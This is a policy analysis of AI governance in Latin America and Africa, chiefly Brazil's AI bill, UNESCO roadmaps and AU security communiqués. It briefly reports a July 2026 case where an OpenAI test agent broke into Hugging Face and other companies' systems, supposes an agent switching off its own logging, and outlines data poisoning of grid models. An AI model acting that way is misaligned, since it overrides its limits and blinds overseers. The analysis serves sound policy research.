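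The ministers also adopted UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which assesses how far a country has carried out the Recommendation. In Montevideo they wanted every country in the region to complete it so that they could compare results. UNESCO trains officials to use it. Digital Watch's *Ecuador and Latin America expand skills in ethical AI with UNESCO training* describes a programme in Ecuador for 30 senior officials from bodies such as the ombudsman's office and the data protection authority, followed by a 20-hour course for telecoms and electoral officials. The training should help them spot unfair systems. But because the assessment measures progress on the Recommendation, it is unlikely to reveal dangers that the Recommendation barely covers.

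### The 2024–2025 roadmap

The working group turned these principles into tasks in its *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024). It lists eleven products in five areas, nearly all due within twelve months.

| Area | Planned products | Closest point to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | A survey of AI rules in the region; a method for designing regulation and supervising compliance; coordination against disinformation | The method could cover rules for advanced models, but its description doesn't mention them |
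| Skills and the future of work | A framework for AI literacy; workshops for political leaders | The workshops could include a session on loss of control |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Guidelines on gender; a study of racism and discrimination in public security | None |
| Environment | A guide to using AI for disaster resilience and conservation; a study of AI's environmental risks | Advanced models appear as heavy users of electricity |
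| Infrastructure | A study of demand for high-performance computing; recommendations on training data | Advanced systems appear as a reason to build more computing capacity |

None of the group's products concerns the dangers of frontier models. The group knew about such models and mentions large language models twice, but only in relation to the electricity they use and the computers they need. The guide on disasters covers how AI can help with floods and fires. The study of public security examines bias in police technology, which is a serious problem in the region and can be documented with existing evidence.

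The way the group chooses its products makes a project on frontier AI unlikely. Officials from the member countries consult one another, then consider feasibility, timing and the technical assistance available. UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank, provide the assistance and the money. CAF has its own guide to designing AI policy, which the Montevideo ministers praised, and says its interest is in productivity and in closing digital and educational gaps. Unlike a gender guide, which needs only a few experts and a meeting room, a test of whether new models help novices make pathogens would require a laboratory, access to the models and people with security clearance. Neither UNESCO nor CAF is an obvious source of these.

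Feasibility is only part of the explanation, since a two-page checklist of questions to ask before connecting an AI agent to a power grid would have cost less than most of the eleven products.

### Santo Domingo and the disinformation group

The second roadmap keeps the five areas and the twelve-month horizon. According to the OECD, the Santo Domingo ministers see it as a move from planning to implementation. The named outputs include an online course on gender and AI, a regional standard for data infrastructure, and studies and workshops on computing infrastructure and on data sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out uses of data. None of them concerns frontier models. The OECD singles out disinformation, unequal access to technology and AI's environmental impact as challenges.

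The roadmap's areas had not changed since Montevideo, although AI agents had improved enormously. This is partly because officials carry unfinished work forward in a rolling plan. The timing was also unlucky, since the Hugging Face break-in came weeks after the summit.

The main addition is the Regional Group of Specialists in Disinformation and Artificial Intelligence. According to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), it will bring together technical specialists, academics and representatives of international organisations. The group will monitor disinformation, produce evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. The roadmap also adds a playbook for responding quickly to incidents. The 2024 roadmap had already planned a subgroup in which national institutions would exchange good practice and develop joint initiatives against disinformation, with a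 focus on elections.

The new specialist group is the most concrete measure against misuse in the process. For one kind of misuse, it would earn at least a partial yes on all four questions. Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's AI ethics work for the region from Montevideo, told SciDev.Net that frequent elections and heavy use of social networks leave Latin America increasingly exposed. Whether this danger is catastrophic depends on its scale. A campaign that convinced millions of people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic could count as large-scale misuse, but a false video that shifts a mayoral race would not.

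The group's tools will have limits. Luciana Benotti, a language model specialist at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, pointed out that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false output in generative models. The group will therefore need people to check claims, which is slow when software can produce thousands an hour.

The group's announced task is limited to disinformation, but governments would also need monitoring, shared evidence and a rehearsed response if an AI agent spread through hospital networks in several countries. Extending the playbook to cover such a case would be easier than founding a new body.

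Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor at Uruguay's University of the Republic, welcomed the group but noticed that the agreement omits the word "sovereignty", which the Montevideo ministers had used for the region's control over its digital development. The word returned in November 2026, when Spain hosted a separate meeting of Ibero-American governments that launched an AI alliance and a "Madrid Declaration". One aim of the alliance is to strengthen digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). Argentina and Paraguay, which had both signed in Santiago and Cartagena, dissociated themselves from the agreement. The declaration sets thirteen priorities for AI that is "safe, ethical and responsible", according to El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA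 para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). The ministers in Santiago had chosen the same three adjectives three years earlier.

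## National bills and strategies in Latin America

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is not yet law, but it would go well beyond the regional declarations by creating duties, fines and a regulator able to suspend an AI system. Some of the duties would apply to developers of general-purpose models regardless of how their customers use the models. However, the bill's rules on risk, incidents and supervision do not mention loss of control, and it defines systemic risk by the effect on fundamental rights.

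### Brazil's risk classes

A commission of jurists wrote the base text of Brazil's AI bill in 2022, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in May 2023, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a set of slides from the lower house. The Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, then rewrote it several times. Gomes' *Complementação de Voto*, his report of 3 December 2024, contains the draft that senators amended two days later and passed on 10 December. The only change they made on 10 December was a drafting change to one article, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.

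The bill sets special rules for two classes of use. It bans the first, *risco excessivo* (excessive risk), which covers systems meant to push people into harmful behaviour, predict who will commit a crime, or produce sexual images of children. This class also includes social scoring by the state, autonomous weapons, and live facial recognition in public places, which the police may use under four exceptions.

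The second class, *alto risco* (high risk), has twelve entries, including software that helps diagnose patients, choose job applicants, rank emergency calls, decide on welfare payments, search police data for patterns of behaviour, or assess people at the border. Anyone who develops or deploys such a system would have to document it, test it and assess its effect on fundamental rights before putting it on the market.

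The high-risk list also includes critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity, but only where the system is a safety device and is decisive for the outcome. There must also be a relevant risk to people's physical integrity and of interrupting essential services "de forma ilícita ou abusiva" (unlawfully or abusively). If a utility's AI agent blacked out a city by mistake, the utility could argue that nothing unlawful or abusive had happened. A regulator would probably reject that argument, but the utility has to classify its system before any blackout happens.

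### What classifying by use can miss

Like South Africa's withdrawn draft, the bill mainly classifies AI by use. That works for tools such as diagnostic software but less well for general-purpose models, which have abilities that their use doesn't reveal. Suppose a clinic in Recife buys an AI agent to book appointments. Booking is not on the high-risk list, and the bill exempts systems that perform only a restricted procedural task. But the developer trained one model for all its customers, so the model behind the agent may also be very good at finding weaknesses in software. The official who classified the system would never have examined that skill, even though it would matter far more than the appointments if the agent started to act outside its instructions.

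Gomes, the rapporteur, came close to this point when several senators wanted to stop treating a company as a developer merely because it had changed a system's purpose. He refused, arguing that a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. The risk also changes when the clinic keeps the same purpose but its supplier replaces the underlying model with a much stronger one.

The list of high-risk uses is open, which helps a little. Regulators could add a new use that met at least one of several criteria, such as harm that is hard to reverse or a high potential for "systemic" damage, with cybersecurity as an example. The addition would still be a use rather than a model, and regulators would first have to consult the public and analyse the impact of the change. That procedure suits a new kind of hiring software better than a newly released model.

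### Duties at the level of the model

The bill covers the model itself in a separate section on *sistemas de propósito geral* (general-purpose systems) and generative AI. It defines general-purpose systems as those trained on large-scale data and able to do many different tasks, including ones they were not specifically trained for. This definition fits frontier models well, but it also fits much weaker ones.

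Every developer of such a system would have to make a preliminary assessment of its risks, including any *risco sistêmico* (systemic risk). If the developer found systemic risk, it would have further duties before a commercial release:

- describe the model
- document the tests and analyses it ran to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks
- document the risks it could not reduce
- use only lawfully collected data, and publish a summary of the training data
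- design the system to use less energy
- write technical instructions that other companies can understand

These duties would apply both to open-source models and to models that customers reach through another company's product. Developers who sell access to their models would also have to cooperate with the businesses that build on them.

The weak point of Brazil's bill is its threshold for systemic risk. The bill defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects from a general-purpose or generative system with "impacto significativo sobre direitos fundamentais individuais e sociais" (significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights), and it sets no numerical threshold for computing power or anything else. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities, and therefore as posing systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic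 operations, unless the developer shows otherwise.

Gomes' text gives "systemic risk" a third meaning, distinct from the European one and the economic one that most drafters in these regions use. Like the EU, it attaches systemic risk to general-purpose models, but it measures that risk by the effect on rights rather than by what the model can do. The definition covers an engineered pandemic, which would violate the right to life, but also a chatbot that gives worse answers to poor people across the country. A developer that tested thoroughly for unequal answers and never for pandemic risk could make a fair case that it had complied, since the bill doesn't list any capability for which developers must test.

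Leaving out a figure for computing power has some merit. Such a figure is easy to check, but it goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less. A standard based on effects doesn't have that problem, but it leaves the developer to make the first judgement about its own model. The regulator could reclassify the system afterwards, if it had staff who could tell when a developer was wrong.

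The duty to document is also modest. A company could meet it by recording a grave risk it could not reduce, and the section does not forbid it to release the model. The bill's penalties include stronger tools. Regulators could fine a company up to R$50 million per infraction, or up to 2% of its turnover in Brazil, and could suspend a system's development, supply or operation. If they had good reason to fear irreparable harm, they could also take preventive measures before a case ended, and so try to stop a dangerous release in time.

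None of this would have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the bill exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. OpenAI was running a test, partly with a model it had not released. The exemption does not cover testing in real conditions, and the test arguably became that when the agent reached the internet. But OpenAI had not planned that, and a Brazilian regulator would have trouble enforcing rules on an experiment in the United States. The gap matters more now that leading developers keep their strongest models for internal use, sometimes for months.

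### How close the bill comes to loss of control

The bill comes closest to naming loss of control as a risk in its criteria for new high-risk uses. One criterion covers systems so hard to understand or audit that this significantly hinders "o seu controle ou supervisão" (their control or supervision). Operators could lose control of such a system, so the criterion deserves half a point for naming the risk. However, it explains only one cause, opacity. A system that is easy to audit might still resist its operators, and the bill does not address AI systems with goals of their own.

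The Portuguese text often mentions *agentes de inteligência artificial* (AI agents), but the term always refers to the developers, distributors and deployers, the companies and public bodies that have the duties, not to AI systems.

The bill's measures address serious risk better than its vocabulary does. People who supervise a high-risk system must be able to understand and interpret it, make decisions about it and intervene, and they must give priority to irreversible impacts. A public body must stop using a system if it can't eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in its impact assessment. Any company that learns of an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights after a system's release must tell the regulator immediately.

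However, a company need not provide human supervision where this is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as it adopts effective alternatives. This exception is sensible for a trading program that acts in microseconds, a case for which India's committee suggested circuit breakers. But it would also excuse companies from supervising an agent too capable or too fast for anyone to follow, when operators are most likely to lose control. Much would depend on what a regulator accepted as an effective alternative.

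Brazil's bill is clear on the fourth question, at least on paper. The data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate a national system called the SIA, made up of the sector regulators, a cooperation council and a committee of scientists. The ANPD would itself regulate any activity that has no regulator. If a power company lost control of an AI agent, the electricity regulator would therefore be responsible, under general rules set by the ANPD. India's guidelines don't assign this responsibility to anyone, but they do mention the risk of losing control of AI, which the bill does not.

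### Serious incidents and the word "segurança"

*Segurança*, like the Spanish *seguridad*, means both safety and security, and Brazil's bill uses it in both senses. The bill's foundations include "segurança da informação" (information security) and "segurança cibernética" (cybersecurity), while the "dispositivos de segurança" in a water network are safety devices. One article requires every company to guarantee "a segurança dos sistemas", which could mean the safety or the security of the systems.

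The debate around the bill often uses *segurança* in a third sense, in the phrase "segurança jurídica", the legal certainty that businesses want from any regulation. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), a business newspaper, lists it first among the official reasons for having AI rules. Gomes uses the phrase to justify limits on regulators' discretion. Counting how often *segurança* appears in these documents is therefore almost useless for measuring concern about dangerous AI.

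Brazil's bill would require companies to report any serious incident, or "grave incidente de segurança". Because "segurança" can mean either safety or security, the phrase alone could be read to cover only security breaches, as India's reporting duty does. The bill avoids this by listing examples: a risk to life or physical integrity, an interruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and grave violations of fundamental rights or the democratic process.

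A water company whose own AI agent shut down a pumping station would therefore have to report it, whether or not a hacker was involved. Some near misses would also count, because a *risk* to life is enough. A less dramatic warning sign, such as an agent trying to switch off its own logging, might not count. After a report, the sector's regulator could order the company to reverse or limit the effects. No other incident rule discussed so far includes this power.

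The duty to report incidents would start in each sector only after its regulator had set a deadline for reports and criteria for how serious an incident must be. Banks might therefore be reporting for a year before hospitals began.

### What the senators changed

The committee weakened the bill's provisions on social media more than those on frontier models.

| Subject | Proposal or earlier wording | Outcome by 10 December 2024 |
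|---|---|---|
| Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory for AI systems | Good practice only, but still compulsory for general-purpose and generative systems |
| Algorithms of internet platforms | On the high-risk list | Removed |
| Risk to information integrity and democracy | A criterion for adding new high-risk uses | Removed |
| Generative AI | Developers must reduce foreseeable risks before a commercial release | Removed |
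| General-purpose duties | Several senators wanted to limit them to high-risk uses | Limit rejected |
| Serious incidents | One senator wanted to delete violations of rights and democracy | Deletion rejected |
| Updating the law | One senator wanted a review by Congress after three years | Periodic studies by the SIA instead |

The removal of the generative AI article is the most important of these changes for catastrophic risk. The article would have required every commercial developer of generative AI, with or without a finding of systemic risk, to identify, analyse and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, freedom of expression and access to information. Regulators could have demanded proof that developers had done this. The remaining duties mostly concern documentation.

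Gomes cut the article on 5 December to protect freedom of expression, according to the minutes of the meeting, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The news site Brasil de Fato reported that the opposition had asked for the cut because the article referred to information integrity. Nobody seems to have wanted it cut because of what it would have done about dangerous capabilities. On 3 December Gomes had defended keeping the related criterion on information and democracy, pointing to discussions at the UN, UNESCO and the G20. He cut the whole article, although removing only the disputed words would have met the objection and kept a duty to reduce risks to life and the environment.

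The refusal to limit the general-purpose duties to high-risk uses matters just as much in the other direction. Those amendments would have given a developer obligations for its model only where someone used it in a listed way, and the bill would have lost its only answer to the problem of the clinic's booking agent. Gomes replied to the amendments that the duties already applied only to models with systemic risk.

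### Where the bill stands

Four senators voted against the bill on 10 December 2024, according to the Senado Federal record, although Jornal Empresas e Negócios reported that the vote was unanimous. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025. A special committee there held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

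Progress slowed in June 2026, when the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an early vote and made further progress conditional on talks with the Senate, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The report by the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, which Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) describes as leaving AI in legal limbo. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described him as keeping the subject in view during the campaign.

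The elections are over, and there is no sign that the Chamber has voted. If the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, so Motta wants an agreement first. The body responsible for AI risk may also depend on a second bill, which the government has proposed to create the SIA. Until one of the bills passes, the most immediate AI rules for many companies are the electoral court's rules for the 2026 campaign, which Startupi describes as severe.

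The delay gives the deputies a chance to update a text that senators settled in December 2024, before AI agents could work alone for a day. Two small changes would do much to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. The deputies could add dangerous capabilities to the definition of systemic risk and apply some duties to powerful models that a company uses internally.

### Brazil's national plan

The Brazilian government's AI plan, the *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* of July 2024, is only a strategy, but unlike the bill it has funding, about R$23 billion for 2024 to 2028. More than half is for innovation in business, and about R$103 million, less than 0.5% of the total, is for regulation and governance.

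Brazil's AI plan has five headings, including infrastructure, training and public services, but none for safety. A project on loss of control would therefore have to compete for funding under the heading with the smallest budget. The plan also aims for a powerful supercomputer and language models trained on Brazilian data. If that succeeds, public institutions would become developers, and the bill would require them to assess their own general-purpose models for systemic risk.

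### Chile

Chile's government introduced bill 16821-19 in May 2024. The bill closely follows the EU's AI Act and sorts AI systems into four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. The levels depend mainly on how a system is used, so the problem of the clinic's booking agent arises here too. The Chamber of Deputies passed an amended version in 2025.

The first principle in Chile's bill, *intervención y supervisión humana* (human intervention and oversight), comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk than anything in the Santiago Declaration, which the same government had negotiated seven months earlier. It says that humans should be able to adequately control and monitor AI systems. This is the opposite of loss of control, so the bill receives part of a point for naming the risk, but the principle doesn't explain how control might fail. The bill also requires human oversight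 of high-risk systems. The responsible body would be the country's new data protection agency, as in Brazil, alongside an advisory council on AI.

Chile's bill also deals well with the double meaning of *seguridad*, which covers both safety and security. Its second principle, *solidez y seguridad técnica*, is the Spanish version of the EU's "technical robustness and safety". It asks developers to minimise foreseeable harm, prevent unexpected failures, and resist outsiders who try to alter a system for illegal purposes. The first two are safety measures and the third is a security measure, so a company can't satisfy the principle through security alone.

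The government updated its national AI policy in the same month as the bill, after an assessment using UNESCO's method. The policy's three parts cover the conditions for AI (such as skills and infrastructure), its development and use, and governance and ethics. Only the bill can create enforceable rules on control.

### Colombia

Colombia chose to adopt an AI policy before an AI law. In February 2025, its National Council for Economic and Social Policy approved CONPES 4144, a national AI policy with actions up to 2030. CONPES documents usually give each action a deadline and a responsible public body, which the ministers who met in Santiago and Montevideo did not do.

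One of the six areas in Colombia's policy is *mitigación de riesgos* (risk mitigation). It could include actions on loss of control, job losses or online fraud, so the heading alone doesn't answer any of the four questions. The policy can direct Colombian ministries but can't bind foreign developers.

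## Large-scale misuse across the three regions

Governments in all three regions write more about people misusing AI than about people losing control of it. Much of the misuse they describe is ordinary crime, such as scams or fake videos of ministers. The same methods become large-scale misuse when used against a power grid or millions of voters, but the governments rarely distinguish the two. They cover disinformation and cyberattacks most fully, and a few also cover autonomous weapons. The African Union, India and Kenya describe misuse in the most detail, but their descriptions don't include biological or chemical weapons.

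### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

India's guidelines go furthest here. MeitY's drafting committee put attacks on infrastructure in two of its six risk categories. Under malicious uses, it lists trojan attacks using AI tools (a trojan is malware disguised as something harmless), model or data poisoning, and "adversarial inputs in critical infrastructure". Under national security, it lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

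These entries cover AI both as a weapon and as a target. Suppose an electricity company trains a model on old sensor readings to recognise faults. An intruder could poison the data by adding readings that label a dangerous overload as normal, and months later the model would miss a real overload. With an adversarial input, the intruder sends the trained model a signal that looks ordinary to an engineer but makes the model misread the state of the grid. The committee doesn't explain the attacks this way, but its examples are specific enough for a security team to know what to test.

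The committee would have CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, monitor weaknesses in AI systems across critical sectors and support tools that detect attacks. The planned incident database would receive classified intelligence on AI-enabled cyberattacks, and the police could work with the AI Safety Institute on using the reports to protect telecoms networks, energy grids and nuclear plants. The committee's preference for evidence of harm is less of a problem here than for loss of control, because attacks constantly produce such evidence.

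The African Union lists cyberattacks among its digital risks and critical infrastructure among its physical ones, both taken from a British paper. It wants member states to upgrade their cybersecurity strategies and develop toolkits for auditing and protecting information systems. Its main legal instrument is the Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. The AU adopted the treaty in 2014, long before chatbots could write malware, but it took effect only in June 2023. Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the AU's work on conflict, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025) that cyberattacks have disrupted the AU's own digital systems.

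In the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*, the ministry lists automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance as misuse. It promises to prioritise "frameworks that safeguard against such threats" but doesn't describe them there. Its table of stakeholders places the National Computer and Cybercrimes Coordination Committee, the government's cybercrime body, among regulators with high influence over the strategy but low interest in it. The ministry advises keeping these regulators informed, but says developers, researchers and investors "must be involved".

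This gap looks less serious because Kenya's cybercrime body, the National Computer and Cybercrimes Coordination Committee, has its own strategy, the *Kenya Cybersecurity Strategy, 2025* (2025). In the foreword to the draft, the interior minister describes cyberspace as the fifth domain of warfare. According to the International Energy Agency's *Kenya Cybersecurity Strategy, 2025*, the strategy sets out steps to strengthen laws and standards, including standards for government bodies and companies that were still to come in March 2026. The question for Kenya is therefore whether those standards will cover AI agents, both as attackers and as software that an attacker could hijack.

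Brazil's bill has rules on serious incidents and Chile's has a rule on outside tampering, but neither specifically requires developers to assess their own models' hacking ability.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why that matters. Nobody at OpenAI told the agent to attack the company, so it wasn't misuse. But the agent got into several companies' systems, and a criminal could order a similar model to do the same. Kenya's phrase "automated cyberattacks" fits such a case better than most of the wording in these texts, which would apply equally to a human hacker who uses AI to write a convincing email.

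### Biological and chemical weapons

The introduction to India's guidelines compares AI to other "dual-use" technologies, including nuclear energy and biotechnology, but doesn't go on to say that AI could help someone misuse biotechnology. Brazil's definition of systemic risk would cover an engineered pandemic but doesn't mention one. Nigeria's strategy lists "Existential Risks" without specifying any. The African Union's strategy takes other threats from a source that also discusses chemical and biological attacks, but leaves those attacks out.

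Security officials usually handle weapons, so the AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflict and terrorism, may be a better place to look than AI strategies. *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1354 (2026)*, from the Council's ministerial meeting in July 2026, records members' concern about terrorists' use of improvised explosives, armed assaults, drones and new digital technologies. Members said that terrorists exploit these technologies for propaganda, recruitment and "operational planning". A terrorist who asked a chatbot how to make a toxin would be doing operational planning, but the Council did not mention toxins or pathogens.

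The Council also asked the AU Commission for a continental framework against terrorist use of emerging technologies, "including" drones, encrypted platforms and digital finance. AI is not among these examples, but it appears in a separate request for guidelines on how governments should use it to counter terrorism, for instance by detecting extremist content. Because "including" leaves the list open, the Commission could add AI-assisted weapons to the framework without a new mandate.

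The governments may still have some protection. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons, and ordinary biosecurity rules can stop an attacker even if they don't mention AI. A laboratory that won't sell dangerous pathogens to unlicensed buyers will refuse them whether they learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. A country with strict licensing and good disease surveillance could be safer than one whose AI strategy discusses pathogens.

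Officials can't learn from such rules that a new model has made an attacker's job easier. Developers have some of that information from the tests that led several of them to add safeguards in 2025. A health ministry that knew the results might tighten its licensing or watch for unusual orders. Some results might reach officials through the records that Brazil's bill would require or the transparency reports that India invites. But neither arrangement gives a particular official the job of passing a warning from an AI developer to the people who control pathogens. This gap is narrower than the lack of a biosecurity policy and would cost less to close.

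### Autonomous weapons and the false forecast

Brazil has the firmest text on autonomous weapons, since its bill would ban them as an excessive risk. India's committee names "lethal autonomous weapons" under national security, in an entry that also mentions counter-terrorism and border security. The committee seems mainly worried about hostile actors having such weapons, and the entry sets no limit on what India's own forces may use. Nigeria's drafters list "AI Arms Race" as a risk factor without explaining it. South Africa's withdrawn draft mentions autonomous weapons only as an example of a physical form AI can take.

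Of these issuers, only the African Union explains how military AI could start a crisis that nobody wanted. In its scenario, an AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side prepares for it, and the other side responds to the preparations. The strategy covers this in a single sentence, so an invented example may help. Two neighbours, Northland and Southland, each use an AI system that forecasts attacks from satellite images, troop movements and social media.

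1. Northland's system misreads a routine rotation of Southland's troops as preparation for an attack.
2. Northland's generals send two battalions to the border as a precaution.
3. Southland's system detects the battalions and forecasts an attack by Northland.
4. Southland's generals cancel leave and move artillery forward.
5. Northland's system treats the artillery as new evidence, and its forecast of war rises. The generals conclude that it was right all along.
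6. Northland sends more troops, and the process repeats from step 3.

Only the first step requires a mistake about what the other side is doing. The battalions and the artillery are real, and each system's conclusion from them is reasonable if it has no information about why they moved. By step 5, the false forecast has led to evidence that seems to confirm it.

How strongly each side reacts determines whether the loop grows. If each move is half the size of the one before, their total never exceeds twice the first (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on approaches 2). If each side matches or exceeds the other's last move, the build-up continues until somebody stops it or a nervous soldier fires. Generals misread each other before they had AI, but software can update a forecast within minutes, and a figure such as "82% likely" may persuade a minister who would have questioned a colonel's hunch.

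A phone call after step 2 could break the loop, and so could an analyst who asked Northland's system for a new forecast that left out every Southland move made after Northland sent its battalions. The AU wants an expert group on peace and security, more research, training for member states and a larger African role in international talks on military AI, but it proposes neither such phone calls nor such forecasts.

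The AU treats the loop as an accident because it can start without anyone intending harm. But an armed group that wanted a war could start the loop deliberately by filling social media with fabricated videos of a convoy near the border. This would combine two of the threats on India's list, disinformation and manipulated data, and the armies might not realise that a third party had deceived them.

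### What the Peace and Security Council decided

The African Union Peace and Security Council held its first meeting on AI in June 2024, five weeks before ministers adopted the continental strategy. In *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)*, the Council asked the AU Commission to develop frameworks for the responsible use of AI in military operations and to study the technology's effects on peace and security. It told the AU's special rapporteur on international law and cyberspace to prepare a common African position on how humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight, applies to AI. It also wanted an advisory group to propose options for governing AI, including its military use, and to report every six months.

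These decisions are more specific than the strategy because most give a named official or department something to produce. The advisory group first met on 6 March 2025, according to Amani Africa. The other work went more slowly.

At a second Council meeting two weeks later, ministers wanted to raise awareness of the misuse of AI, particularly military AI, by non-state actors, according to Amani Africa's *March monthly Digest 2025* (2025). They called for an African charter on AI and suggested an "AU Watch Centre" to monitor trends. However, they didn't mention their earlier requests for the study and the military frameworks, and Amani Africa warned that such omissions were sure to make follow-up difficult.

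In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)* (2026), ministers asked the Commission in April 2026 to speed up a study the Council had first requested 22 months earlier. A broader common African position on AI, also due since 2024, was still unfinished. The advisory group had made progress on a policy brief.

The April text contains the AU's best wording on weapons. Ministers expressed concern about the "potential weaponization of AI" and called for rules in line with humanitarian law and "meaningful human control". In debates on autonomous weapons, this phrase generally means that a person must understand an attack well enough, and have enough time, to refuse it. An officer with two seconds to approve a target on a screen would be unlikely to qualify. The ministers didn't define the phrase, so each army could set its own standard.

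In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026), two analysts at Amani Africa, welcomed the April meeting as a move away from the enthusiasm of 2024. But they thought the Council should pay more attention to lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous drones and algorithmic targeting, in which software selects whom or what to attack. They also warned that different parts of the AU were writing AI policies that might not fit together.

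The AU's handling of conflict forecasts is an example. In its strategy, the AU warns that a wrong prediction can set off an escalation. In April, the African Union Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to add "predictive analytics" to the Continental Early Warning System, which looks for signs of coming conflict. The warning and the request are compatible up to a point. An AU forecast can go to mediators, who might use it to arrange the phone call that Northland and Southland needed, whereas an army's forecast goes to commanders. But a government that already suspected its neighbour could treat a false alarm from the AU as confirmation. The ministers asked for "due consideration to ethical governance and capacity constraints" but did not mention false alarms. Requiring analysts to check every AI warning against a second, independent source would be sensible.

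The most visible change since 2024 has been the use of drones and the jamming of satellite navigation. According to Amani Africa, by March 2025 the Islamic State's West African branch had used armed drones, and jamming in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo had affected flights. In July 2026, the African Union Peace and Security Council described terrorist groups that had drones, mounted coordinated assaults on military bases, and attacked cities and critical infrastructure. It said such groups were gaining ground from the Sahel to the Horn of Africa and into parts of the continent's south.

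These reports show that armed groups with modest means can obtain equipment that once belonged to states, which makes the Council's worry about non-state actors less speculative. They don't show that AI chose any of the targets, since a person can fly an armed drone by remote control. In response, the Council mostly wants practical measures: joint task forces against terrorists' use of advanced technology, better training, and the expansion across Africa of a cybersecurity programme that the AU's counter-terrorism centre already runs.

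### Why disinformation gets the most attention

Nearly every issuer that describes misuse mentions disinformation, and several give it more space than any other kind. The African Union has a separate action area for it and fears "untraceable deepfakes", damage to elections and trust in government, and hate speech that increases violence. MeitY's committee lists disinformation under both malicious uses and national security, and calls harmful deepfakes a "growing menace" that requires immediate action. Kenya's ministry writes that deepfakes are eroding trust in institutions and in processes such as elections. The Latin American ministers have set up a specialist group on disinformation but on no other kind of misuse.

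One reason is that officials have already seen this kind of misuse, whereas they have to imagine an AI-assisted pathogen attack. An organisation used ChatGPT to write comments around Ghana's presidential election, and Brazil's electoral court issued AI rules for the 2026 campaign while Congress was still debating its AI bill. Such cases are easy to explain to ministers, who may themselves appear in fake videos.

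Disinformation is also an easy topic for the bodies that write these texts to take up. UNESCO, which supported both the AU strategy and the Latin American process, has a mandate that covers communication and information, and it already runs media literacy courses. Electoral courts and broadcasting regulators can act against fake videos without security clearances or a laboratory. Foreign ministers can support work against disinformation without disclosing anything about their armed forces. At a ministerial meeting of the Peace and Security Council, Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, called for African systems to monitor and quickly respond to information manipulation, according to APAnews' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*.

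The African Union Peace and Security Council has been concerned about false information in conflicts since 2024, when it asked for AI tools to counter fake news and for action on AI-generated false information. Some of the harm falls on particular groups. The Council's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1334 (2026)* (2026) comes from a March 2026 meeting on women's leadership against new threats, including AI and technology-facilitated violence.

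The proposed measures are weaker than the alarm would suggest. The African Union relies mainly on media and information literacy, the skills people need to judge what they read and watch. It wants a continental framework, courses for officials, lessons in schools and an annual awareness week. A voter with these skills may well check a suspicious video before sharing it, but can't check hundreds of messages a day, some of them tailored to that voter's worries. The AU also recommends a legal framework for digital platforms, which could shift more of the work to companies, but it says little about what they would have to do.

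India's committee prefers technical standards, and wants experts from government, industry and universities to develop global ones for showing where content came from and whether AI made it. One method is a watermark, a signal that a developer builds into a generated image or recording so that software can recognise it later. The committee admits that malicious actors can get around such tools and that tracing content can threaten privacy. Watermarking also depends on the developer's cooperation, so an organised campaign would probably choose a model without it.

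Binding rules are harder because the free-expression objection that weakened Brazil's bill has some force. A government with the power to order the removal of false political claims could also use it against true ones. Detection tools raise the same problem. The Council wants AI that can find extremist content, but a system that reads everyone's messages could also be used for the unauthorised surveillance that Kenya's ministry lists as a form of misuse. Safeguards would therefore have to cover misuse by officials as well as by foreign propagandists.

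Fraud gets much less attention than propaganda, although it may reach more people. The AU briefly lists fraud, scams and impersonation, and notes that scams already affect women and girls. Kenya's ministry mentions fraud chiefly as something banks and telecoms companies use AI to detect. Neither discusses fraud on a scale that could threaten an essential system. Kenya is a leader in mobile money, and if cloned voices persuaded thousands of people to empty their accounts on the same day, customers could become afraid to use the service, which would be closer to catastrophic risk than most of the fake videos in these texts.

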